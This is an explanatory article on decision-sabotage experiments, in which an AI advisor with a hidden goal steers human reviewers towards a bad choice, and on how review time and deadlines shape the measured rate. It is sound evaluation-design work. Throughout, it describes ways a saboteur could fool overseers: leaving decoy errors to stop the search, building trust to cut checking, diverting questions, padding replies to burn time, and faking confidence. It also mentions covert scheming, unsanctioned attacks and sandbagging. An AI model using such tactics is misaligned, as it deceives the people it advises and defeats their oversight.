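# Time-limited human overseers in decision-sabotage experiments

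## What a decision-sabotage experiment measures

In a decision-sabotage experiment, people make a decision with advice from an AI model that follows a hidden goal of steering them to a bad choice. The experimenters count how many people choose the bad option and how many realise that the advisor may be working against them. The experiment is meant to test whether an organisation that takes advice from AI could rely on its staff to catch an advisor with a harmful goal. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton et al., 2024) introduced this kind of evaluation.

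The score depends on the human overseers as well as the model, though it can look like a property of the model alone. A person had to make each bad choice, and that person may have been tired, badly paid, new to the subject or ten minutes from the end of the session. Anyone who designs such an experiment or judges its result needs to know how much of the score is due to the overseers.

### The parts of the experiment

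A decision-sabotage experiment needs a decision with a right answer, which the designers fix before the first participant arrives so that they don't have to argue afterwards about whether a choice was bad. It also needs reading material, such as a contract or a set of test results, that contains enough information to work out the right answer but takes effort to get through.

The advisor is the model under test. Experimenters can write its hidden goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives but its user does not see. The reviewer, or overseer, is the human participant who makes the decision and could catch the bad advice. The review time is how long a reviewer is allowed to check the advice. Many reviewers stop early, so the time they use is a separate figure. A deadline is binding if it stops reviewers before they would have stopped by themselves.

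Two outcomes come out at the end: whether the reviewer chose the bad option, and whether the reviewer noticed anything.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran an experiment with most of these parts. Their 233 participants worked through hypothetical money problems or emotional ones, each with one best option and three harmful ones that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent, and rated them again. Some got a neutral agent, some an agent with a hidden aim, and some an agent with a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. In the money problems, participants moved to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the plain hidden-aim agent and about 60% with the agent that also had the tactics, both well above the rate with the neutral agent. Without being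 asked, 29% of the participants who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, against 13% with the plain hidden-aim agent. Measuring only harmful choices would not have shown this difference, but with roughly 39 people in each group it comes to about six people, so it is at most weak evidence that the tactics made the agent easier to spot.

### A case from start to finish

In this invented example, a city wants to buy twenty electric buses and run them for twelve years. A reviewer must choose between bids from two manufacturers, North and South, by picking the one that costs less over the twelve years. North charges €480,000 a bus and guarantees its batteries for all twelve years. South charges €440,000 a bus but guarantees its batteries for only six years, according to a clause on page 41 of the tender file. Each South bus will therefore need one replacement battery, which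 a price list on page 56 puts at €90,000. North costs €9.6 million in total, while South costs €8.8 million plus €1.8 million for batteries, or €10.6 million. The correct choice is North, which costs €1 million less.

The reviewers are students paid a flat fee. Each gets the sixty-page file, thirty minutes and a chat window with the advisor, whose hidden goal is to get South the contract. The advisor begins by saying that buying from South would save €800,000, that both makers guarantee their batteries, and that delivery times are the same. These claims are all true, but the advisor leaves out how long the guarantees last.

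One student checks the purchase prices against the file, finds them correct and signs for South after eleven minutes. This is over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Another student asks how long each guarantee runs, gets a vague reply and searches the file for "guarantee", which leads her to page 41. She picks North and writes in the closing questionnaire that the assistant seemed to favor South.

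An experiment might put 100 students through this and have another 100 from the same pool do the same task with the same model, this time instructed to help honestly. It would assign students to the two advisors at random.

| Outcome | Advisor with hidden goal | Honest advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Chose South, suspected nothing | 41 | 17 |
| Chose South, reported suspicion | 5 | 1 |
| Chose North, suspected nothing | 38 | 77 |
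| Chose North, reported suspicion | 16 | 5 |

The sabotage rate is the share of decisions that end in the bad option the model was steering towards, here 46%. Some students would have picked South anyway, through haste or bad arithmetic. The honest baseline measures this as the share of bad decisions when the same kind of reviewers get honest advice under the same conditions, here 18%. Excess sabotage is the sabotage rate minus the honest baseline, here 28 percentage points.

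The experiment separately measures the suspicion rate, the share of reviewers who report that the advisor may be steering them. It was 21% in the sabotage group and 6% in the honest group, where the advisor was doing its best for the reviewers and any suspicion was a false alarm. Suspicion and correct choices did not always coincide. Five students suspected the advisor but still chose South, while 38 got the right answer without noticing that anyone had tried to stop them.

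### Why one rate mixes three things

The 46% rate depends on the model's skill, on how hard the advice is to check, and on the limits of the people checking it. With the same model, the rate should fall if the guarantee clause is moved to page 1 or if the checkers are people who buy buses for a living, and it should rise if they have ten minutes instead of thirty.

The sabotage rate depends on both how well reviewers check and how persuasive the model is, so the rate alone can't separate the two. Let *s* be the chance that a reviewer finds the flaw, and *f* the chance that a reviewer who has not found it follows the advice. If nobody who finds the flaw follows the advice, the sabotage rate is (1 − *s*) × *f*. The rate is 48% when reviewers hardly check (*s* = 0.2) and the model makes a mediocre case (*f* = 0.6), and also when reviewers are diligent (*s* = 0.5) and the model makes a nearly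 irresistible case (*f* = 0.96).

Much of *s* depends on how long the reviewer spends checking. The detection curve gives the chance that a reviewer has found the flaw after a given checking time, and when the reviewer stops can matter more than anything the model wrote. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI-written brief. One checks it against the sources, finds two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. If the errors had been deliberate, the sabotage would have failed against the first analyst and succeeded against the second.

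Item response theory, the branch of test psychology that separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions, makes the problem precise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory's standard formula for the chance of success as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is ability, *b* is difficulty, *a* is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Because ability and difficulty affect the result only through their gap, a weak saboteur with an easy job and a strong one with a hard job can both succeed exactly half the time. In a decision-sabotage experiment the reviewer is part of *b*, so a careful expert raises it and a short time limit lowers it. An experiment with one model, one tender file and one pool of students can reveal only the gap. Separating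 θ from *b* requires testing several models at several levels of difficulty.

There is some direct evidence that the score depends on the overseer. In *The Illusion of Choice*, people and AI agents made decisions with known right answers, using an assistant that drew on poisoned sources and was instructed to slant its findings. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points for the people and up to 28 for the agents. These are maximum effects, so the comparison is rough, but the same kind of manipulation had very different effects on the two groups.

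Subtracting the honest baseline removes the mistakes people would have made anyway. But the remaining 28-point difference was measured on students who had thirty minutes and a flat fee, so it may not apply to overseers working under other conditions.

### Which conclusion, and which reviewers

The underlying worry is about what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and finds that only about half came with any such evidence. One of its recommendations is to measure only the phenomenon of interest. If a reasoning test also requires a strict answer format, some of the failures will be formatting errors. In the bus case, the unwanted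 factors are the students' reading speed and their patience with price lists.

The experiment supports some claims better than others. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, and they quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can only be inferred. The experiment supports the claim "Students with thirty minutes chose South 46% of the time" well, because it concerns a criterion. Claiming that "This model is skilled at deception" requires much more evidence, since deception skill is a construct.

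People draw at least four conclusions from a sabotage rate, each of which needs different reviewers: that the model can fool a careful expert, that it would fool the staff of a particular workplace, that it is better at fooling people than another model, and that models are getting better at it.

To show that a model can fool careful experts, experimenters have to recruit reviewers who know the subject, have a reason to care about the result, and have enough time to keep checking until they are satisfied. In the bus example, these would be procurement officers with a whole afternoon for the review. The students' 46% is almost no evidence of how such officers would do, because the clause the students missed is one an experienced buyer might well look up first.

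To support a claim about a particular workplace, an experiment should test that workplace's staff, or people very like them, with their usual deadlines, tools and distractions. Testing experts without time pressure would make the workplace look safer than it is. Applying results from another setting is also risky. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested one model on 10,101 people in three countries. The model was most effective at shifting choices about investments, less effective on public policy and least effective on health. Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Staff also work with the same assistant for months, whereas a participant may use it only once. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that language models became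 less persuasive over repeated interactions, though the models it tested are now old. Realism is a weakness across the field. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of dangerous model properties, including deception and persuasion, and gave none their top grade for how well the results carry over to real use.

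Comparing two models places fewer demands on the choice of reviewers, but the resulting ranking may hold only for the pool tested. The reviewers need not be experts or resemble any organization's staff, provided that both models face the same pool under the same conditions and reviewers are assigned at random. The pool must also not be so gullible or so sharp that both models score about the same. Suppose one model persuades 80% of the reviewers who miss its flaw, while a second persuades only 60% but hides its flaws better. Hurried reviewers find the first model's flaw 10% of the time and the second's 5%, which gives sabotage rates of 72% and 57%. Careful reviewers find them 70% and 25% of the time, which gives rates of 24% and 45%. The ranking reverses, so which model is better at sabotage depends on who the reviewers are.

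To measure whether models are improving over several years, the reviewers have to stay constant while the models change. People who have used AI every day for two years may have become warier or more trusting, and either shift would look like a trend in the models. The safest design tests the old model again alongside the new one, with reviewers recruited in a single round, because reusing a score from an earlier year would compare two populations of reviewers as well as two models.

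### Ability and willingness

All four conclusions concern what a model can do once somebody has given it a harmful goal, not whether it would take up such a goal unprompted. Uuk and colleagues call the first a capability and the second a propensity. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents in which AI systems covertly pursued goals of their own, urges researchers to distinguish the two more clearly. In tests of propensity, researchers give the model no harmful goal and observe what it does. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that none of four Claude models began sabotage unprompted in 297 research scenarios. In September, however, UK AISI reported that another model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

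A decision-sabotage experiment cannot fully separate a model's ability from its willingness, because the model may perform the task without full effort. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate will probably fail at persuasion tasks, and that an observer could easily mistake this for a lack of skill. Something similar may have happened in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, who suspect that built-in safeguards on medical topics are one reason their model did worst on health.

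Trying harder to manipulate does not guarantee success. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative tactics, it used them in 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's minds on policy. A count of manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for the sabotage rate. A low sabotage rate may mean that the reviewers were good, that the model was clumsy, or that it declined to take part without saying so. Experimenters have to read the conversations to find out which.

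## How review time changes the sabotage rate

In the bus example, one student signed for South after eleven minutes, with nineteen minutes left. The detection curve gives the probability that the student would have found the clause on page 41 in those nineteen minutes. In its simplest form, the curve models checking as a search for a hidden object.

Suppose that a reviewer who has not yet found the flaw always has the same chance of finding it in the next moment. If a flaw takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it in a very short stretch of Δt minutes is Δt/κ. Each stretch multiplies the chance that the flaw is still hidden by (1 − Δt/κ). As the stretches get shorter, the product over V minutes approaches e^(−V/κ), so the chance of having found the flaw within V minutes is

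s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

If students take 20 minutes on average to find the guarantee clause, a student has a 42% chance of finding it within 11 minutes and a 78% chance within 30. The share of students who haven't found it halves every 14 minutes, so the early minutes of checking lower the sabotage rate far more than the later ones.

The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed this law for the US Navy in the 1940s. In *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, Koopman (1956) treated a human lookout's separate glimpses as essentially independent trials, which keeps the chance of detection constant from one moment to the next. In October 2026, Lijo applied the law to people who check AI-written drafts, but tested it only on AI reviewers.

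### Flaws that more time does not reveal

Under this formula, a reviewer with enough time finds everything, which real searchers do not. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) deals with soldiers looking for military targets, who often fail to find the target however long they look. The paper therefore multiplies the curve by a ceiling P, the share of targets that an observer would ever find:

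s(V) = P × (1 − e^(−V/κ))

Here κ is the average time a reviewer takes to find a flaw, counting only flaws the reviewer can find, and 1 − P is the share of flaws the reviewer would miss even with unlimited time.

A flaw can belong to that share even if it is in plain sight. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) distinguishes detecting an object from recognising it as the one sought. A student may read on page 41 that South guarantees its batteries for six years and not realise that the city will have to buy new ones. Similarly, perhaps 70% of the lesions that radiologists miss on mammograms are visible once somebody points to them, according to *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024).

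Li, Hulleman and Wolfe also worked out how to separate bad luck from blindness. They asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed every display twice, without saying so. If misses are pure chance, the share of targets that a person misses both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. If some targets are impossible for that person to find, the share will be higher. With P1 and P2 as the two miss rates and P12 as the share missed twice, the unfindable share is

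d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

For example, if people miss half the targets each time and 40% of them both times, d is 37.5%. With clear letters on a plain background, the researchers could not distinguish d from zero. When they put letters of varying contrast on a noisy background, roughly like the texture of a mammogram, people repeated more of their misses. A subtle flaw in a long document is probably closer to the noisy case, but the same test would be hard to run because reviewers would remember the document.

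### Two models that change places

The ceiling matters because a model can hide its flaws either by putting them where they take a long time to find or by choosing ones that reviewers don't recognise when they see them. For example, two models might be equally good at persuading reviewers who have found nothing, but differ in how they hide flaws. Reviewers can find all of model A's flaws, taking 15 minutes on average. They can find only 60% of model B's flaws, however long they look, but take just 2 minutes on average to find those.

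| Checking time | Flaws missed, model A | Flaws missed, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 82% | 53% |
| 10 minutes | 51% | 40% |
| 14 minutes | 39% | 40% |
| 30 minutes | 14% | 40% |
| 60 minutes | 2% | 40% |

An experiment with a three-minute limit would show A to be much the better saboteur, but the ranking would reverse with a one-hour limit because the curves cross near 14 minutes. Both rankings would be correct for their time limits, and a larger sample would only make each one more certain.

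Single-number summaries don't solve this problem. The average time that successful reviewers needed would be 15 minutes for A and 2 for B, which makes B look harmless. *What probability distribution describes search?* describes a similar real case. Observers who used sharper thermal sensors took longer on average to find their targets, because they were finding difficult ones they had previously missed. The paper recommends ranking sensors by P/κ, the slope of the curve at its start, because a tank crew needs to see the enemy first. By that measure, reviewers catch B's flaws at 0.30 per minute and A's at 0.07. That ranking is correct for overseers who glance at the advice, but not for those who spend an hour on it.

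### Reviewers who choose when to stop

So far the checking time has been fixed. In most experiments the designer sets only a limit, and reviewers decide how much of it to use. Lijo derives the best stopping time from costs, using a result on the best use of search effort from Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*. Let q be the reviewer's belief about how likely the advice is to contain a flaw, R the cost of repairing a flaw once found, and c the cost of missing it, both in minutes of work. A reviewer who checks for V minutes expects to spend

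V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

minutes in all. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. With the simple curve, that stops being true at

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Below q† the reviewer should not check at all.

Suppose a flaw takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a reviewer thinks one piece of advice in ten is flawed. The first minute of checking has roughly a 2% chance of finding a flaw (10% times one fifth). If a missed flaw wastes 600 minutes, catching it saves 590, so the first minute of checking is worth nearly 12 minutes, and the reviewer should check for V* = 12 minutes. If a missed flaw wastes 30 minutes, catching it saves 20, so the first minute is worth less than half a minute and a sensible reviewer signs straight away.

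A time limit matters only if it is shorter than V*. The table gives the share of flaws that reviewers with a limit that short would miss.

| Cost of a missed flaw | 5-minute limit | 30-minute limit | 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 600 minutes | 37% | 8% | 8% |
| 6,000 minutes | 37% | 1% | 1% |

Doubling the limit from 30 minutes to 60 changes nothing in any row, because every reviewer has already stopped. Raising the stakes from 600 minutes to 6,000 changes nothing in the first column, because the deadline stops the reviewer first. An experimenter who varied only the limit, or only the stakes, could easily conclude that it has no effect on oversight. The stakes here are what the reviewer personally stands to lose. A student on a flat fee loses nothing if the city buys the wrong buses, so by this arithmetic the student should not check at all, and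 any checking must come from conscience or curiosity. Experiments on pay test how far money can change that.

The formula also implies that an advisor can get more flaws past reviewers without hiding them better. When no deadline binds, reviewers miss a share q†/q of the flaws, so the share depends on how often they expect the advisor's answers to be flawed. With c = 600, a reviewer who expects a flaw in 10% of cases misses 8% of the flaws. If a run of accurate, friendly answers lowers that expectation to 2%, the reviewer stops after about 4 minutes and misses 42%. Every piece of advice in the sabotage group is flawed, whatever the reviewers believe. The instructions and practice rounds help form that belief, so they can change the sabotage rate as much as the choice of model does.

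Lijo tested this last effect on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked nine figures in a business brief against company filings. Of the drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this rate, no wrong figure got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong one. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the missed errors came from skipped lookups.

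The same reviewer did not follow the formula in detail. In 96% of the reviews where it had the true error rate, it checked either none or all of the nine figures, and it switched between the two near the point where its stated costs broke even. People also depart from the formula. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) had ten students inspect printed circuit boards, and varied how common the faults were and what mistakes cost. The students stopped after one or two complete scans of the board. When they were looking for a single kind of fault, how long they searched depended only on which kind it was, and not on the defect rate or the costs. The sample was small and inspecting circuit boards differs from reviewing contracts, but the result is a reason to trust the formula more for the direction of an effect than for the number of minutes.

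Lijo proves that for any detection curve, exponential or not, a reviewer who minimises expected cost never checks longer after becoming more trusting. But the exact V* depends on the curve being exponential and on the reviewer committing to a checking time in advance. In the example, letting the reviewer stop as soon as they find a flaw only raises the longest worthwhile search from 12.3 minutes to 12.8.

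### Where reading advice differs from scanning the sea

Koopman (1979) insisted in *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws* that anyone using a detection law must state the physical conditions it assumes and base its numbers on objective evidence. Several of those conditions are doubtful for people who check advice.

A constant search rate implies that the reviewer forgets which pages they have already read. Someone who reads the file once from front to back does better in the long run. If finding the flaw takes 15 minutes on average, a reviewer who reads the whole file this way in 30 minutes has a 10% chance of finding it within three minutes and is certain to find it within 30, provided that they recognise it. With a constant search rate, the chances are 18% and 86%. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, written for searches of Navy workstation displays, treats memory-free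 and exhaustive search as two extremes between which real results should fall. Reviewers who skim, jump about and reread are probably somewhere between the two.

The rate can also depend on the deadline. Edwards, Vollmerhausen and colleagues (2002) found in *Recent improvements in modeling time limited search* that trained military observers located targets faster when they had a time limit, sometimes as short as three seconds, than when they only knew they were being timed. False alarms per second also rose, though not in proportion to the targets found. A short limit may therefore impair review less than a curve based on unhurried reviewers would predict.

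Even a generous time limit may affect people who finish early. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solved Raven's matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. Under a 20-minute limit, the average participant used only half the time, yet accuracy was lower than with no limit. Participants had hurried from the start, apparently because they knew there was a limit. Removing a stated limit could therefore affect the sabotage rate, even if extending it from 30 minutes to 60 would change little.

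Time limits also distort the estimate of κ. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (Wilson, Devitt and Maurer, 2005) points out that the average finding time is shorter under a limit than without one, because the slow finds never happen. If κ is 15 minutes and the limit is 10, reviewers who succeed will take 4.4 minutes on average. An experimenter who used that average as κ would underestimate κ by a factor of more than three. If reviewers can find every flaw given enough time and the exponential curve holds, dividing the total checking time of all reviewers, including those who failed, by the number of finds gives a fair estimate.

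Reviewers also differ in speed, and the share of flaws missed by a mixed pool does not follow a single exponential. Suppose that half the reviewers need 5 minutes on average to find a flaw and the other half need 45. After 10 minutes the pool misses 47% of the flaws, and after an hour it still misses 13%, nearly all of them in the slow half. The pooled curve drops steeply and then flattens out, much as it would if some flaws were unfindable. Researchers who stop the experiment at an hour can't tell from the pooled curve alone whether the remaining flaws are unfindable or some reviewers are just slow, and more time would help only if the reviewers are slow.

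Fatigue further reduces the benefit of extra review time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A reviewer checking a price list is unlikely to gain as much from the fortieth minute as from the fourth.

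When targets are rare, people also want more evidence before they call something a target, an effect the stopping rule leaves out. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the frequency of targets from 50% of displays to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30% in a well-known experiment. Part of the usual explanation is that people give up sooner, as the formula would predict. But Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons and found that people also shifted strongly towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare, with no consistent loss in the ability to tell targets from other items. The shift was bigger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but time limits made no reliable difference to it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in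 *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied people who watched a continuously changing display, where nobody has to decide when to give up, and also attributed the misses to the higher demand for evidence.

Lijo's AI reviewer corrected every error it looked at, but a person who thinks sabotage very unlikely may look at the six-year guarantee and let it pass. More time won't necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists slower responses among the remedies that failed to improve the detection of rare targets.

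The formula also assumes one flaw per piece of advice. An advisor that plants several gives the reviewer more chances to find one, which should help, but the reviewer may fix a small error and stop looking. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. A saboteur could exploit it by leaving a wrong date on page 2 for the reviewer to catch. People also differ in how they search for more than one target. When Drury and Chi's students had to look for two kinds of fault, four looked for the easy kind first and six looked for both at once, so two students given the same time could have different chances of finding the difficult fault.

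*What probability distribution describes search?* limits its simple formula to cases where neither the target nor the background changes. The assumption that the flaw stays the same during the review fits decision-sabotage experiments worst, because the advisor can respond to the reviewer's questions. If a student asks about guarantees, the advisor can delay them just as they get close to the flaw by suggesting they compare the delivery terms first, which will take ten minutes and turn up nothing wrong.

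Longer sessions also give the advisor more time to persuade, which can raise *f*, the chance that a reviewer who has found nothing follows the advice. In model B, where 40% of flaws are unfindable, if *f* rose from 0.6 after 14 minutes of conversation to 0.9 after an hour, the sabotage rate, (1 − *s*) × *f*, would rise from 24% to 36%, even though reviewers had more than four times as long to check. Experiments that vary the review time could test whether this happens with real advisors. The possibility is a good reason to record time spent reading the file separately from time spent in the chat.

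### The speed–accuracy trade-off

Psychologists have studied the same problem in quicker decisions for over a century. In 1911 Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer, sorted their answers by how long they had taken, and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews the work that followed. Researchers usually fit the relation with a curve that has three parts: a minimum time before answers are better than chance, a rate at which accuracy then rises, and a level at which it stops rising. The rate and the level correspond to 1/κ and P in the detection curve. The minimum time also has a counterpart, since a reviewer must read enough of a tender to know what a flaw would look like. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reports that time pressure consistently produces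 the trade-off in visual search, including X-ray image screening.

Heitz's main warning, which also applies to sabotage rates, is that an average from a single time condition mixes up how hard the task is with how careful people chose to be. Heitz and a colleague compared people with high and low working memory on a task with deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. Both groups were at chance when they answered very fast, and both appeared to reach the same accuracy given enough time. They differed only in how quickly their accuracy rose between those points, so a single deadline at either end would have shown no difference. Measuring how accuracy changes with time takes at least three deadlines, spread over the range of times that people would take if left alone. Deadlines that are too short produce guesses, and ones that are too long have hardly any effect.

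The comparison is limited because most of these experiments concern choices made in under a second. The laboratory curves also understate the danger of time pressure when the advisor is a saboteur. A person who runs out of time in the experiments guesses, which gives 50% accuracy when there are two options, whereas a reviewer with no time to check relies on the advice. The rate of bad choices is then *f*, which could be 90% for a persuasive advisor.

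Heitz also shows why grouping people by the time they happened to take is a poor substitute for setting the time. In simulations where longer deadlines always improved accuracy, accuracy within a single deadline could rise, stay flat or fall as answers got slower, depending on whether wrong answers tended to be faster or slower than right ones. The bus experiment could easily produce the falling pattern, with the students who checked longest making the worst decisions. A student who finds the guarantee clause in minute six picks North and leaves, while one who never finds it may keep reading until minute thirty and then sign for South.

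## Choosing how much time reviewers get

Experimenters who set the review time, rather than grouping reviewers by how long they took, must first decide how to impose it. Thirty minutes can be a hard deadline, after which the tender file closes. It can be an on-screen countdown that turns red at zero but lets the reviewer continue. Or it can be an average, where the reviewer has three hours for six tenders and divides the time as they like.

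### Deadline, countdown or quota

A hard deadline gives the clearest measurement of how time affects detection, because nobody can exceed it. But some reviewers will not have chosen by then. Suppose that 20 of the 100 students are still reading after thirty minutes, and that 34 of the other 80 have signed for South. Dropping the unfinished cases gives a sabotage rate of 42.5%. If the 20 students had to choose on the spot, 12 might pick South, which would make the rate 46%, but it could be anywhere from 34% to 54%. The designers need a rule for these cases before they start. A simple one is to warn reviewers two minutes before the end and then require them to choose.

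A countdown can change people's behaviour even if they can keep working after it reaches zero. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people puzzles in which they used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half the groups saw no clock. The others saw one clock for the session and another that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, then continued into negative numbers. Among people who saw the recommendation before answering, the clocks cut the average time per puzzle from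 76 seconds to 41, well under the 60 seconds allotted, and raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%.

The average score of these people fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. Most of the recommendations were good, so accepting them faster did little harm. Reviewers in a sabotage group don't have this protection, because the advisor always steers them towards the bad option.

Experts respond to countdowns too. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three quarters of the time, but specialists could still answer late. The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance each specialist moved from their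 first estimate by that distance plus the remaining gap to the AI's estimate. Ignoring the AI would score 0 and adopting its estimate would score 1. Reliance averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The measure counts following good advice as well as bad, so this is not quite a rise in over-reliance.

The specialists' confidence was almost the same with the countdown (3.63 on a five-point scale) as without it (3.65). If reviewers in a sabotage experiment respond similarly, their confidence ratings will not show that a deadline has weakened their checking.

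Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists' real deadlines apply to a batch of specimens rather than to each one. A quota reproduces this pressure, but it also lets reviewers spend more time on advice they distrust, so the time each tender gets depends partly on what the advisor wrote. Reviewers might spend ten minutes checking an advisor that sounds certain about South, and fifty checking a hesitant, honest one. Real offices run the same risk, but in an experiment it means the experimenter no longer controls the checking time. A hard deadline therefore suits an experiment on how detection depends on time, and a quota suits one meant to represent an office.

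### What a hurried reviewer falls back on

More time usually helps people resist bad advice that they see at the start, though the effect can be small. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a class from ten facts about the student. They told participants that an AI predictor was 85% accurate. In 8 of the 36 test cases they reversed a correct AI prediction, which is close to sabotage. Each person worked through four blocks in random order, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and could not move on early. People followed the reversed predictions 52% of the time with 10 seconds and 33% with 25. With so few people, the size of this drop is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 27 percentage points.

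Making people wait removed any reward for rushing, whereas the bus students can go home after eleven minutes. A designer who wants to know what reviewers could find, rather than how long they are willing to look, might also keep everyone at the task until the time is up.

A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 people, gave weaker evidence that extra time helps. One group had 17.5 seconds for every case. Another had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, with no explanation. On the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, the first group got 36.4% right and the second 37.5%, so the extra seconds made almost no difference. People who had 25 seconds and no AI got 61.8% right. With the same time, seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by about 24 points.

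Another group had the varying time limits and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The group's accuracy on those cases was 43.8%. No group saw the confidence label with ordinary limits, so the label alone may explain this result. A saboteur could also easily abuse the label by expressing high confidence in its worst advice.

People who got the varying time limits without an explanation agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions than the other groups did. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long limits made the AI look worse than it was. An experimenter who gives reviewers more time for some tenders than for others could tip them off in the same way.

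Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found a result that seems to point the other way. Their participants answered spatial reasoning and counting problems alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Limiting the time for the first stage affected the two kinds of problem differently. Giving people more time in the second stage made them more likely to follow the AI.

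These findings fit together if a hurried person mostly keeps whatever answer is already in front of them. In the study by Cao and colleagues, participants had formed their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, so a short second stage protected that answer and a long one gave them time to be persuaded by the AI's. When the advice comes first, a hurried person would keep the AI's answer instead. The second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues offers some support. Among people who had to answer before they saw the recommendation, the clocks raised over-reliance only from 36% to 44%, which could be chance. The explanation is still a guess, and the tasks it covers are quite different from one another.

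If it is right, the designers of the bus experiment could change the effect of a deadline by having students write down a provisional choice before the chat opens. That would probably lower the sabotage rate, especially under a short time limit. Adding this step would be realistic only for offices where people form a view before they consult the AI.

### Talking time and checking time

The students in the bus experiment have a single time limit for both reading the file and talking to the advisor. A longer limit therefore gives the students more time to check and the advisor more time to persuade them, and the experiment measures only the combined effect.

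For example, suppose reviewers miss 51% of flaws after ten minutes of checking and 14% after thirty. Suppose also that a five-minute chat persuades 60% of the reviewers who have found nothing, and a twenty-minute chat persuades 90%. The sabotage rates would be as follows.

| | 10 minutes of checking | 30 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5-minute chat | 31% | 8% |
| 20-minute chat | 46% | 13% |

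The longer chat raises the rate by half, whichever checking time reviewers have, so it would be better to recommend more checking time and less chat time. An experimenter who lengthened both together would see the rate fall from 31% to 13% and might recommend longer sessions instead.

A shared clock also lets the advisor use up checking time by writing long replies. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word reply takes eight minutes to read, more than a quarter of the students' time. A model could get a higher sabotage rate this way without hiding the flaw any better or making a more convincing case.

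The simplest remedy is to time the chat and the checking separately. The students might have ten minutes for the chat, then twenty minutes alone with the file. Closing the chat is artificial, because staff can normally go back to an assistant with a question. It also takes away the advisor's chance to answer an awkward question with a distraction. A compromise is to leave the chat open during the checking but cap the number and length of the replies.

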